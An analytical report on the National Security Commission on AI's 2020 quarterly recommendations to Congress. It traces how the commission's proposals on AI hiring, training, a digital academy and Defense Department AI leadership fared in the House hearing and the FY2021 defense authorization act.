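# The National Security Commission on AI's 2020 quarterly recommendations to Congress

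## How the commission advised Congress and how the House committee reviewed its work

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary, independent body that advised the US Congress and the president from 2019 to 2021. Congress created it in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019. The NDAA is the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Congress told the commission to work out how the United States could advance AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" for national security and defense. The preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* lists competitiveness, research investment, workforce and training, military risk, ethics and data standards among the commission's topics. The commission's term was originally due to end in October 2020, but Congress added a year in the next NDAA and set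 March 2021 as the deadline for a final report.

The commission had fifteen members. Congress, the secretary of defense and the secretary of commerce appointed them, according to Levine (2020) in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. Large technology companies were well represented. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* lists commissioners from Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, plus one from In-Q-Tel, a venture fund affiliated with the CIA. The other members included scientists, former officials and a university president.

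In November 2019 the commission delivered its *Interim Report*, an initial assessment with seven guiding principles and 27 preliminary judgments. The report mostly diagnosed problems, and the commission made its detailed requests to Congress in three memos in 2020.

### Three memos in one year

In NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the March memo, the commissioners explained why they were advising Congress every quarter rather than saving their recommendations for a final report, as such commissions usually do. They wrote that holding ideas back for a year would "not serve the national interest." The president had just sent Congress his budget request, and lawmakers were starting work on authorizations and appropriations for fiscal year 2021. A report in March 2021 would come too late for that work. Six months later, in *Joint Written Testimony* to the House, Schmidt, Work and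 colleagues (2020) added that they had settled on the plan together with the House and Senate Armed Services Committees.

The March memo is more than seventy pages long and has seven parts. Six are public: research funding, the Defense Department's use of AI, the government's AI workforce, computer hardware and 5G networks, cooperation with allies, and responsible use. The seventh, on foreign threats, went to Congress and the executive branch as a classified annex. The commissioners also attached a funding table and draft legislative language, so a congressional office could put a proposal into a bill with little extra work. They told the House in September that they had made over 80 recommendations so far. Since 35 of those came in July, more than 45 came in March.

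The July memo, NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations*, is about ninety pages long and covers six areas: the Defense Department's own research laboratories, military and administrative uses of AI, technical talent, export controls and investment screening, the State Department, and a framework for ethical development. Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations* reports that commissioners approved the memo's 35 recommendations unanimously. Much of the memo is longer-term than the March one, and the commissioners described the changes they wanted as "the work of a generation." Many of the recommendations are for actions by departments that need no new statute.

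NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), released in October, was the longest of the three and also served as the second interim report that Congress required. It has 66 recommendations over more than 260 pages, again with draft legislation and a funding chart. Trade press coverage says that commissioners approved 71. The most likely explanation is that a few items were merged or dropped between the vote and publication, or that reporters counted sub-items separately, but this is a guess. The figure of 66 is safer to use because it appears in the co-chairs' own letter.

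Much of this advice had little to do with a defense bill. In March the commission recommended a senior official as the national security point of contact for AI, and a working group on joint AI projects that would start with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In July it proposed a technology council and a bureau for cyberspace security and emerging technology inside the State Department. It also recommended that the United States work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. In October it called for a technology council led by the White House, with a technology adviser in charge of a national competitiveness strategy. A president or cabinet secretary could do much of this without legislation. Where legislation was necessary, it often fell to committees other than those that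 write the defense bill.

### Where the memos fell on the defense bill's calendar

An NDAA starts as two bills, one drafted by the Armed Services Committee in each chamber. Each committee amends its bill in a session called a markup, and the full chamber then amends and passes it on the floor. Negotiators from both chambers merge the two bills in a conference, and both chambers vote on the merged text. It then goes to the president, whose veto Congress can override with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Besides spending levels, the finished law typically includes organizational reforms, new or changed defense policies and mandatory studies, according to Ott and Kamarck (2021) in *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*. Most of the commission's requests to the armed services committees were of those kinds.

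The March memo arrived while the committees were still drafting. The House committee held its markup on 1 July 2020. The amendment log (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020) lists a "package of recommendations" from the commission under the name of Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican. The amendment was part of an en bloc package, a group of amendments that a committee approves in a single vote, normally because nobody objects to them.

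The July memo came too late for that step. Commissioners approved it on 20 July, the House passed its bill, H.R. 6395, on 21 July, and the Senate passed S. 4049 two days later. An idea that first appeared in July therefore had almost no chance of a committee markup or a floor amendment that year, unless it matched text already in one of the bills. By October, only the conference was left. Conferees are supposed to settle differences between two existing texts, but they sometimes add new material, so the October proposals still had some chance. Each would have needed a negotiator willing to push for it and a reason not to wait for the next year's bill, which was the more realistic target. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported in March 2021 that Stefanik and her Democratic colleague Jim Langevin hoped to put more of the commission's final recommendations into the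 bill for fiscal year 2022.

The conferees issued their text on 3 December 2020. President Trump vetoed the bill over disputes unrelated to AI. The House overrode the veto on 28 December by 322 votes to 87, and the Senate did so on 1 January 2021 by 81 to 13, according to LexBlog. The bill became Public Law 116-283. Towell (2021) calculates in *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act* that its total came within 1 percent of the $731.7 billion the administration had requested.

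An NDAA authorizes programs and sets the amounts that Congress may provide, but the money comes from separate appropriations acts. The House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2020) dates this division to 1920, when the House moved all appropriations back to a single Appropriations Committee. A request for new money therefore needed approval from two sets of lawmakers. The commissioners wrote the March memo with this in mind. They generally proposed reallocating money within the existing total for defense programs, but they wanted larger agency budgets for civilian research, including a doubling of non-defense AI research funding to $2 billion. The armed services committees could not provide that increase.

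### Eleven House provisions and a friendly hearing

Langevin, of Rhode Island, chaired the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities, and Stefanik was its senior Republican. The subcommittee handled Defense Department policy on science and technology, cyber security and military intelligence. In March 2018, Stefanik had introduced a bill to create a commission of this kind, and Langevin described the commission as the committee's own creation. Together they sponsored 11 provisions in the House bill that drew on the March memo, with the support of the full committee's chairman, Adam Smith, and its senior Republican, Mac Thornberry. Most of the provisions came from the memo's part on the workforce.

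Neither sponsor listed the 11 in public remarks at the hearing that followed. In their written testimony, Schmidt and his fellow commissioners set sections 217 and 241 through 249 of the House bill beside the commission's own proposals. These are probably ten of the 11. Six of them concern hiring, training or exchanging staff, which fits Langevin's description. The eleventh may be section 5107, on a task force to plan shared computing for researchers, although that section was in a separate division of the bill that incorporated a freestanding AI act.

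The hearing took place on 17 September 2020, eight weeks after the House vote and before the conference. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), covers an hour and 39 minutes. The four witnesses were Schmidt, Work, the former communications regulator Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths, who led the commission's workforce group. They were there partly to lobby, and in their written testimony they called it "crucial" that the provisions in the two bills become law. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations* reported the same message.

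The tone was warm throughout. Stefanik called the 11 amendments "truly a remarkable achievement," and Langevin used the word "extraordinary" three times in his closing thanks. Schmidt summed up his position as "We want America to win." The panel included no outside critic to argue that a recommendation was too expensive, unnecessary or wrong. It also had no witness from the Defense Department, although several proposals concerned how the department should be organized. When Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked why the department had not accepted the commission's advice on who should oversee its AI center, Work, a former department official, had to answer in its place. He said he thought the department was happy with how things were going.

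Some questions were still pointed. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who had worked at the Pentagon, said that "we always have these commissions" while the department's structure and incentives keep new technology out, and she asked what change would fix that. Anthony Brown, a Maryland Democrat, cited a federal study in which facial recognition systems falsely identified African-American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. He complained that he had found hardly anything about diversity in the commission's first-quarter work. Schmidt called Brown's framing "starkly correct." Griffiths pointed to testing and a broader workforce, and said the next memo would look at schooling and routes into the field without a college degree. Stefanik was the only Republican to ask questions aloud, though Langevin had warned that votes would interrupt the afternoon. Michael Waltz of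 Florida sent his questions in writing.

Late in the hearing, Langevin asked which of the commission's most consequential recommendations Congress had not yet acted on. Schmidt named the workforce, because without people who understand the technology the other gains "will be lost in the bureaucracy." Griffiths agreed and added that incremental changes would not be enough. Clyburn named money. Work ranked the workforce first, the proposed National AI Research Resource (shared computing and data for researchers) and higher research spending a close second, and then microelectronics and work with allies. The House bill already contained many workforce provisions, but the three who put the workforce first wanted something bigger. Schmidt called one July proposal, a national academy to train civil servants in digital technology, "perhaps, our strongest recommendation."

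Langevin also asked which other committees the commission was dealing with. Schmidt named only the two armed services committees, and Work added the intelligence committees. In a written answer for the record, Work listed a dozen more, including Appropriations, Judiciary, Foreign Relations and Energy. The list suggests that much of the program fell outside the jurisdiction of the members holding the hearing.

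### Closed meetings and interested commissioners

The commission worked in private for more than a year after it began. In September 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group that focuses on privacy and civil liberties, asked the commission for its records and access to its meetings. The commission acknowledged the request but did nothing more, and EPIC sued two weeks after making the request. Levine reports that, by EPIC's count, the commission had held more than a dozen meetings and received over 100 briefings in the preceding six months.

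Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the government twice. In December 2019 he held that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so it had to hand over existing records on request. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, a type of body that must announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its papers. McFadden rejected this on 1 June 2020 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, finding that the two sets of duties were compatible. He also rejected a fallback argument that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have exempted the commission from the advisory committee rules. He wrote that they were temporary and intermittent employees who all had day jobs.

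The first public meeting followed on 20 July, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020), and Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reports that the parties settled the case a year later. The commission's final report lists five public plenary sessions, more than 2,500 pages released under information requests and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. But the commission wrote the March memo before any of its meetings were open, and the House committee adopted its package nearly three weeks before the first public session. The public therefore had the least opportunity to follow the development of the recommendations with the best chance of becoming law.

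The commissioners' outside interests also drew criticism. The Wired article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) points out that their companies competed for Pentagon contracts, including the $10 billion JEDI cloud computing project, and that Schmidt had invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and the military, goes further in Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, arguing that the commission's independence is an unexamined assumption. She sees its membership as a new version of the military-industrial complex, with big technology companies in place of traditional arms makers.

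Nobody raised the conflict of interest at the September hearing. The commissioners came closest to addressing it when they answered a written question from Waltz about working with industry. They wrote that American companies make many of the breakthroughs in AI and that their investments "dwarf federal R&D," so the government needs their help. In the final report they also stressed bipartisan consensus and wide consultation with civil society. The companies' role in AI is a good reason to hear from industry experts, but it does not explain why people with a financial interest should vote on the advice. Consensus among fifteen members is weak reassurance when several of them share that interest. The concern applies strongly to the July proposal that the Defense Department create incentives to deploy commercial AI products, but much less to a change to the military's aptitude test or to a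 government academy that would compete with those same companies for graduates.

### What counts as adopted

Some overlap between the commission's recommendations and the FY2021 NDAA was bound to happen because both covered AI extensively, so it is easy to overstate the commission's success. The act's National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, for example, builds on earlier bills, according to LexBlog, and one of those dates from 2019, before the commission's first memo. The CHIPS for America Act, a bill to support semiconductor manufacturing, was already before Congress when the commission endorsed it in July, though the endorsement may have helped.

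A fairer test counts a recommendation as adopted only when a provision can be traced to a memo through the commission's draft legislative language, its testimony, or statements by the sponsors. In the House debate of 8 December, a speaker praised "a series of recommendations" for getting AI right at the Pentagon (Congressional Record, 2020), but that remark is too general to link any one section to a particular memo. A recommendation is more accurately described as "altered" when the final text keeps only part of it.

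The test relies on evidence from interested parties, which is a weakness. Sponsors like to show that the commission they created was worthwhile, and commissioners like to show results. Schmidt, for example, told the subcommittee that the commission had been working with members and their staffs to turn its ideas into specific recommendations. A documented trail proves where a provision came from, but it cannot prove that Congress would have done nothing without the commission.

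Published counts of the commission's recommendations in the act differ. One trade article says the act included 17, while the commission counted 19, according to *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security*. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter summary of the latter article, says the recommendations were in "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone, which is hard to believe because the original article says the United States has few laws specifically about AI. Nineteen is the best available figure. It can be higher than the number of House provisions, 11, because the Senate had its own AI provisions and one section can contain more than one recommendation.

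The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body that Congress had set up for cyber security, offers a comparison within the same act. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, counted 25 of the commission's 52 legislative recommendations in the conference text, or 48 percent (FDD, 2020). It estimated that commissions not formed after a disaster had historically seen about 31 percent of their recommendations adopted in full. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) announced 26 on 3 December but later settled on 25. Readers can check the count against a table, *Cyberspace Solarium Recommendations in FY21 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020), which matches each recommendation by number to sections of the act. Recommendations and sections correspond only loosely, since recommendation 1.5 alone accounts for seven sections. Without a similar table, the AI commission's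 count of 19 is much harder to audit.

The AI commission has no percentage that can be fairly compared with the Solarium Commission's 48 percent, because its totals mix requests to Congress with requests to the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House, whereas the Solarium figure covers only legislative proposals. Nineteen is less than a quarter of the 80-odd recommendations in the March and July memos, and about an eighth of the total once October's 66 are included. The Solarium Commission also had the advantage of including sitting legislators, Langevin among them, who could put its proposals into the bill themselves, while the AI commission had to find sponsors.

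## Hiring and training AI staff for government

In its March memo, NSCAI wrote that the government already had "the vast majority" of the legal authorities it needed to hire AI specialists but used them slowly or not at all. Technologists often waited six months or more for a federal job and received other offers in the meantime. Personnel officers had most of the discretion over hiring, and some had told world-class programmers and AI practitioners that they were underqualified. Agencies' personnel records also did not show which employees could code, so managers found them by reputation or word of mouth.

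Much of the evidence for this came from interviews with unnamed officials. It shows convincingly that these failures happened, but not how often.

The law also limited how the Defense Department could hire AI staff. The department's Cyber Excepted Service lets managers hire without following the standard federal rules, but the statute ties it to Cyber Command and the military units that support the command. Most AI jobs have nothing to do with Cyber Command, so a manager who wanted to fill one this way had to seek an exception for each position.

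### The March remedies

The first of the memo's fifteen workforce recommendations was to open the Cyber Excepted Service to AI posts. The commissioners preferred this to a new hiring system because the number of separate hiring powers already confused managers. They also wanted people hired this way to be able to move into ordinary federal jobs without competing as outsiders.

The combined "Cyber and AI" service fit poorly with the memo's position that AI and cyber security are different fields. At the September hearing, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said AI needs were "automatically bundled with cyber missions" and asked why the two workforces should be separated. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Griffiths replied that the missions and the university programs differ, and that the commission wanted to add AI to the existing mechanism without crowding out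 cyber. His answer is consistent, since two professions can share a hiring rule, but a combined service would have done little to reduce the confusion Trahan described.

Several recommendations would change who chooses recruits and how. Personnel officers would take a short course on AI, software jobs and the faster hiring powers. Within a year, 20 percent of those who hire technical staff would have to pass it, and the share would rise by ten points a year to 80 percent. Technical experts would pick their own colleagues, personnel officers would handle the process, and commanders would be accountable for the results. Senior commands could also exempt particular jobs from the federal qualification standards. The memo gives the example of a 19-year-old with a proven record in AI competitions who, under those standards, could enter government only at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay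 scale.

Résumés can be a poor guide to AI skill, because many AI experts have a degree in another subject and some have no degree. The commission therefore proposed that applicants also submit portfolios. A résumé would still decide who passed the first screening, and experts would then judge three examples of the applicant's best work. The commissioners asked for a trial in one major office or command. They warned that the method would be "ineffective and potentially harmful" if experts did not take a larger part in hiring and personnel staff could not understand a portfolio.

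Security clearances caused delays even after a job offer. The agency in charge of investigations aimed to take 80 days for a top secret clearance and 40 for a secret one. The commission wanted AI, data and software recruits to get interim clearances within 30 days for top secret and 20 for secret. It conceded that putting these recruits first would be contentious, because almost every organization thinks its own experts deserve priority. As a simpler fallback, it proposed giving recruits an unclassified place to work while they waited.

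For existing staff, the commission proposed a compulsory AI course every year for five years at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The Army had recently cut compulsory training because it distracted from preparing for combat, but the commission argued that well-run AI training would be worth the time. It also proposed a voluntary scheme in which employees who finished an approved online course could earn bonuses, promotion points or time off, including a 72-hour pass for service members. A separate coding test would work like the military's foreign language test, with extra pay for high scores and a note in the personnel file. The commission acknowledged that the test would miss some AI experts because they do little programming.

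The commission also wanted to find talent among people who had never written code. The Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, which helps decide recruits' jobs, had its last major revision in 2002. A new part would test computational thinking, which is the ability to break a problem into pieces, build a model that a person or machine can work through, and improve it after checking the result. Griffiths told Trahan that the military did not "even really know" who could code.

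The remaining proposals would bring outsiders into government. Government laboratories would hire professors part-time, at least ten per laboratory and half of them in AI, partly so that the professors would steer students toward public service. Some laboratories already did this, but the commission could not tell how often or with what results. Student interns would qualify for a permanent job after 220 hours of work instead of 640. More officers and civil servants would spend time at AI companies, and company staff would spend time in government. One existing exchange sent five defense employees to industry for six months and took five industry employees in return.

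### What reached the bills

In their testimony, Schmidt and colleagues named seven workforce provisions they supported in the House and Senate bills. House sections 242 to 245 covered training for personnel officers, unclassified workspaces, portfolios and rewarded training. House section 246 and Senate section 216 covered part-time faculty, House section 249 covered exchanges with companies, and Senate section 239 covered the aptitude test.

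The list was probably missing one item. Section 222 of the House committee's version of the bill, U.S. Congress' *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020), is titled "Measuring and incentivizing programming proficiency," which is nearly word for word the title of the commission's tenth workforce recommendation. This section is also more likely than the computing task force to be the eleventh provision that Langevin and Stefanik sponsored, because it is in the bill's defense division with the other ten.

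About eight of the fifteen recommendations had a provision in at least one bill. The commission cited none for the wider Cyber Excepted Service, faster clearances, compulsory training, exemptions from qualification standards, easier internships, broader cyber scholarships or the shift of hiring decisions to technical experts. Jurisdiction explains some of these omissions, because internships and qualification standards fall under the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the whole government. It does not explain the rest, because the commission had asked the armed services committees directly for the wider Cyber Excepted Service and faster clearances. The committees seem to have preferred trials, courses and new options to changes that would have disrupted an existing queue or required time from everyone.

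Both chambers' bills limited the faculty program to the Defense Department, although the commission also wanted it at the Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. The commission called the Senate's aptitude test provision "a variation of our recommendation."

### What reached the enacted law

Section 1751 of the final act, Public Law 116-283, most clearly matches a commission recommendation, though one the commissioners had not mentioned in their testimony. *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the section. It gave the secretary of defense 180 days to review how the department used direct hiring for AI, data science and software staff. The secretary then had to issue new guidance so that leaders would, if needed, "assume greater responsibility for the results of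 civilian hiring."

The March memo uses almost the same words about commanders, but as part of a memorandum that the commission wanted the secretary to issue on his own authority. The commission had asked Congress only for bonuses for experts who refer recruits. Congress therefore turned a request to the Pentagon into law. The explainer mentions neither the bonuses nor any reduction in the power of personnel officers. The similar wording is strong evidence of where the section came from, though a statement from a sponsor would be stronger.

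Section 1751 also required little, since a department can review and reissue its guidance without hiring anyone faster. The March memo had proposed better measures, such as time to hire, the number of offers made under each system and the share of offers accepted.

Stanford HAI's explainer is weak evidence about what happened to the other requests. It sets out to cover every provision that "speaks to AI," and it has no entry for the sections on workspaces, portfolios, faculty, exchanges or the aptitude test. But a section on portfolios for "certain technical positions" need not mention AI, so the omission does not show that the conferees dropped it. The commission counted 19 adopted recommendations, while the explainer has only 20 entries for the whole act, and several of those, such as an AI center at the federal weather and oceans agency, match nothing in the commissioners' testimony. The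 commission was therefore probably counting some provisions that the explainer leaves out, and the workforce sections are good candidates.

In the table, "not listed" means only that the explainer has no entry.

| Request | Provision in the bills | Provision in the enacted law | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the Cyber Excepted Service to AI posts | None cited by the commissioners | Not listed | No provision traced |
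| Train personnel officers in AI hiring | House 242 | Not listed | None known |
| Unclassified workspaces for recruits | House 243 | Not listed | House title refers to personnel awaiting clearance, not only AI staff |
| Judge applicants by portfolios | House 244 | Not listed | House bill kept it as a pilot, as requested |
| Track and reward AI training | House 245 | Not listed | No provision traced for the compulsory course |
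| Test and reward coding skill | House 222 | Not listed | None known |
| Part-time university faculty | House 246, Senate 216 | Not listed | Both bills limited it to the Defense Department |
| Talent exchanges with companies | House 249 | Not listed | Commissioners said the House text captured their request |
| Computational thinking in the aptitude test | Senate 239 | Not listed | Senate text was a variation |
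| Make leaders answer for technical hiring | None cited by the commissioners | Section 1751 | Became a review and new guidance; no mention of referral bonuses |
| Digital Service Academy | None cited by the commissioners | Not listed | No provision traced |
| National Reserve Digital Corps | None cited by the commissioners | Not listed | No provision traced |

### A civilian academy and a digital reserve

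By July NSCAI had decided that repairing the hiring system would not be enough. Two scholarship programs already paid for degrees in return for government service. CyberCorps produced about 275 graduates a year, and the Defense Department's SMART program about 315, with roughly half of its 2019 awards in digital subjects. NSCAI considered these numbers too small and thought that graduates scattered across many universities lacked the shared training and sense of mission that help military officers shape their services.

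The commission proposed a US Digital Service Academy, an accredited federal university modeled on the military academies. Students would pay nothing for tuition, room or board. They would study subjects such as AI, software engineering or computational biology, and intern at companies and government agencies in the summers. From the first day of their third year, they would be committed to working as civil servants for five years after graduation. Students would rank the agencies and careers they wanted, and the academy would match those choices with the government's needs.

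The proposed academy would take years to produce graduates, and its full cost was unclear. It would spend its first two years finding a site and recruiting faculty, admit 500 students in the third, and graduate its first class in the sixth or seventh. The commission requested $40 million for the first two years of administration, not including land and buildings. By the commission's figures, a scholarship in the existing programs cost about $70,000 per student per year, so supporting 500 more students would have cost about $35 million a year and could have started much sooner. On cost and speed alone, scholarships look better. The argument for the academy depends on the culture it would create, as the military academies supply only 15 to 20 percent of new junior officers but a much larger share of senior leaders. It is uncertain whether a civilian college could do the same for dozens of unrelated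 agencies. The commission also asked for 185 more scholarships a year.

The proposed National Reserve Digital Corps was for people who would not leave their careers for government. Members would work at least 38 days a year, about the same as a military reservist, as advisers, teachers or developers. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, would appoint full-time leaders, who would each recruit a team. In the memo's example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needs a better database and staff who can manage data. Four reservists spend 14 days on the database, and two spend ten days training staff. The agency pays for their time, and the law protects their regular jobs as it does for military reservists. Members could also receive up to $50,000 for education or student loans.

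The corps would have been cheap to try, at $16 million over two years for five teams. Its weak point was conflicts of interest, because members employed by technology companies would advise agencies that might buy from those companies. Under the memo's plan, members would be responsible for identifying their own conflicts and stepping aside.

Chrissy Houlahan questioned the witnesses about both ideas. When she asked whether students wanted such an academy, Schmidt said there was "infinite appetite for this idea, if we can find the money." As evidence, Clyburn said that the military academies receive far more applications than they can accept. Neither cited a survey of students. Schmidt also said the academy could in theory charge tuition, which contradicted the memo.

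The discussion of the corps was less clear. Clyburn said it was patterned after the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which pays for a student's degree in return for later military service. Houlahan, who had attended Stanford on an Air Force ROTC scholarship and owed a good deal of service afterwards, could not see how that model suited people with little time to give. Schmidt first called the corps a "somewhat lighter version" of ROTC, then agreed with her that it followed "a reservist model." Clyburn apologized for the confusion, which arose because the memo used both models. The corps itself was based on the reserves, but it included a ROTC-style scholarship in return for five years in the corps.

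Michael Waltz asked in writing about both an academy and an ROTC-style program. He cited the University of Florida, which was about to teach AI across all its disciplines with help from a new supercomputer, and asked how the government could draw on universities like it. The commissioners replied that scholarship programs already resembled ROTC and that the academy and the part-time corps would add two more routes into government. They did not address his Florida example, so they did not fully explain why Congress should build a new university rather than pay existing ones to do more.

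Nothing suggests that the FY2021 NDAA created either institution. Stanford HAI's inventory of AI measures includes neither, and such a list is less likely to omit a new federal university for digital skills than a smaller provision. Both proposals also appeared only as the two chambers were finishing their bills, and extended well beyond the Defense Department. In September, Clyburn was still asking members to develop the necessary legislation.

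Departments could fix some of their recruiting and retention problems without higher pay or a new academy. Trahan also asked for new ways to recruit technical staff more quickly, noting that some of the most competitive companies do not necessarily pay the most. Schmidt said that many people would serve for low salaries but were driven away by waiting three months for an offer, being put in the wrong job category, or having an email account so small that they had to keep clearing it out.

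### Schools, careers and immigration in the October memo

The October memo added 21 workforce recommendations and seven on education. Many of the workforce recommendations backed programs that the armed services had already started, such as the Air Force's Digital University and a Navy community college that would teach 40,000 people online. NSCAI also wanted the military to create career fields in software, data science and AI, so that specialists could be promoted without giving up technical work. Generals, admirals and senior civilians would take a short course on new technology every two years. The commission proposed opening some posts only to leaders certified in emerging technology, a change it intended for the next year's defense bill.

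The education proposals were far more expensive. The largest, a second National Defense Education Act, would provide $8.05 billion over five years for 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 graduate fellowships and 500 postdoctoral positions in science and technology. Another $2.7 billion would go to retraining workers, and $30 million to a pilot in community colleges. Griffiths had told the subcommittee that the commission was also looking at schools, but the memo's summary has no recommendation for them.

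Section 5401 of the enacted law directed the National Science Foundation to fund AI teaching and research, from schools to two-year certificates. This provision should not be credited to the October memo, because the House bill had contained a freestanding AI act since July.

Immigration received more attention at the hearing than in the recommendations. Langevin asked what the country would lose by keeping Chinese students out. Schmidt said he had been surprised by how many of the best American papers had Chinese graduate students among their authors, and that research would suffer without them. He backed the proposed Pathways Act, which Langevin said would let the secretary of defense name critical fields of study and would begin with just ten people. In their written answers, the commissioners called skilled immigration important for enlarging the talent pool quickly. The October memo's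 opening letter also mentions "recruiting the best minds from around the world," but none of the 28 talent recommendations in its summary deals with visas.

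## Defense Department leadership and the responsible use of AI

By 2020 some parts of the Defense Department were already using AI successfully. In its March memo, NSCAI argued that these local successes would not spread without pressure from the top. Earlier review teams had studied obstacles such as slow purchasing rules and unclear authority one by one, but they had worked within the department's existing structure. The commission expected their reforms to produce little more than local gains.

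The commission's model for a stronger push was the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, which the Defense Department set up in 2014. The deputy secretary of defense led the panel with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the military's second-highest officer, and the principal deputy director of national intelligence. They oversaw a search for new ways to preserve the military's technological lead, including the Third Offset Strategy, an effort to prepare for war against advanced adversaries. Department leaders dissolved the panel in 2018 and made its work part of the broader effort to carry out the new National Defense Strategy. The commission believed that experience since then had shown that emerging technology needed its own high-level committee.

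The evidence that the 2014 panel succeeded is thin. The commissioners credited it with focusing senior leaders on the problem, but they named no weapon or program that resulted from it. They gave a stronger example from the 1970s, when Secretary of Defense Harold Brown and his under secretary Bill Perry led a group that helped bring stealth aircraft and precision-guided munitions into service. Robert Work had helped to lead the 2014 panel as deputy secretary for most of its life, so when he recommended reviving it, he knew how it worked but was not a neutral judge of its value.

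### Three requests about who should be in charge

The commission's first request was for a steering committee on emerging technology with the same three leaders as the old panel. Under the memo, the committee could direct changes to existing programs and find money for risky prototypes, but the commission's draft bill let it only make recommendations to the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence. Those two officials could have created the committee themselves, but the commission wanted a law so that the committee would outlast changes of leadership.

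The commission's second request was that the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the department's central office for applying AI, report to the secretary instead of the chief information officer. The secretary could delegate this oversight to the deputy secretary but no lower. The JAIC would be responsible for AI applications, and the chief information officer would remain responsible for the wider digital overhaul. Congress had set a precedent in the previous year's NDAA by putting the Strategic Capabilities Office, another center for military innovation, back under the deputy secretary.

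The commission also wanted a three-star general or admiral to run the JAIC. The director planned to retire in the summer of 2020, and the department was considering a civilian successor. The commissioners thought the armed services would listen more readily to a senior officer with operational experience, who would also understand what commanders needed. They wanted to keep the option of a civilian director later, but their draft bill required a three-star officer, so Congress would have had to change the law again to allow a civilian. The draft also did not require operational experience.

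The enacted text appears in U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021).

| Request in March | House bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee led jointly by two defense officials and one intelligence official | Section 241: a committee without the intelligence community | Section 236: the secretary "may" create a committee of defense officials; expires on 1 October 2024 |
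| JAIC director reports to the secretary or deputy secretary | Section 217: makes the change | Section 232: reports to the deputy secretary for two years, with an option to continue |
| JAIC director is a three-star officer | None cited by the commissioners | No rank set in sections 231 to 236 |

Section 236 kept the proposed steering committee but made it much weaker. It allowed the secretary to create the committee, which added little because the secretary already had that power. It also set an expiry date, which defeated the aim of making the committee permanent. Congress limited membership to Defense Department officials. They included the under secretary for intelligence and security, so military intelligence was represented, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was not. In September, Schmidt and colleagues had told the House that connecting the defense and intelligence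 communities was "a central goal" of the proposal. The negotiators may have wanted to avoid placing duties on an office that other committees oversee.

The JAIC request fared much better. The commission had always been willing to accept the deputy secretary as the director's superior, and Congress required the director to report to the deputy "without intervening authority," which removed the chief information officer from the chain. The weakness was that the requirement would lapse after two years unless the deputy secretary decided to extend it and notified the defense committees at least 30 days before it expired.

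These sections of the law did not include the three-star rank. Schmidt and colleagues cited the Senate committee's report on its bill, which supported the idea, but such a report does not have the force of law. The department kept the rank on its own, and Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps took over the JAIC in October 2020.

### Questions about structure and data

Slotkin's question about structure at the September hearing concerned the armed services, which had made their own decisions with only "a notional kind of signoff" at the top. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Work said he welcomed the services' experiments, but that only a strong push from above would change the whole department. The steering committee would look at "the forest," while the JAIC helped plant and tend the trees. Schmidt suggested that Congress judge the department by speed.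 He called 15-year product cycles for weapons "crazy" because the technology advances before a weapon is finished.

Neither answer dealt with the incentives that Slotkin had blamed. A committee of senior officials can set priorities, but officers still depend on their own services for promotion. Section 231 of the act came closer to her concern. It required the department to report on the careers of service members assigned to the JAIC, including the jobs they took afterwards and any harm the assignment did to their prospects.

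Chrissy Houlahan pointed out that the secretary could have moved the JAIC at any time, and asked why senators should support a law to force the change. Work praised Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, and said the center was starting to "hit its stride" under him. He thought the two jobs should separate "over time," since Deasy's office also handled cloud computing and data strategy. When Houlahan pressed him for a timetable, he said the sooner the better. Schmidt added that some people had opposed creating the JAIC at all until the secretary forced the issue. Neither man named anything that had gone wrong under the existing arrangement, so their case for the move was about future growth.

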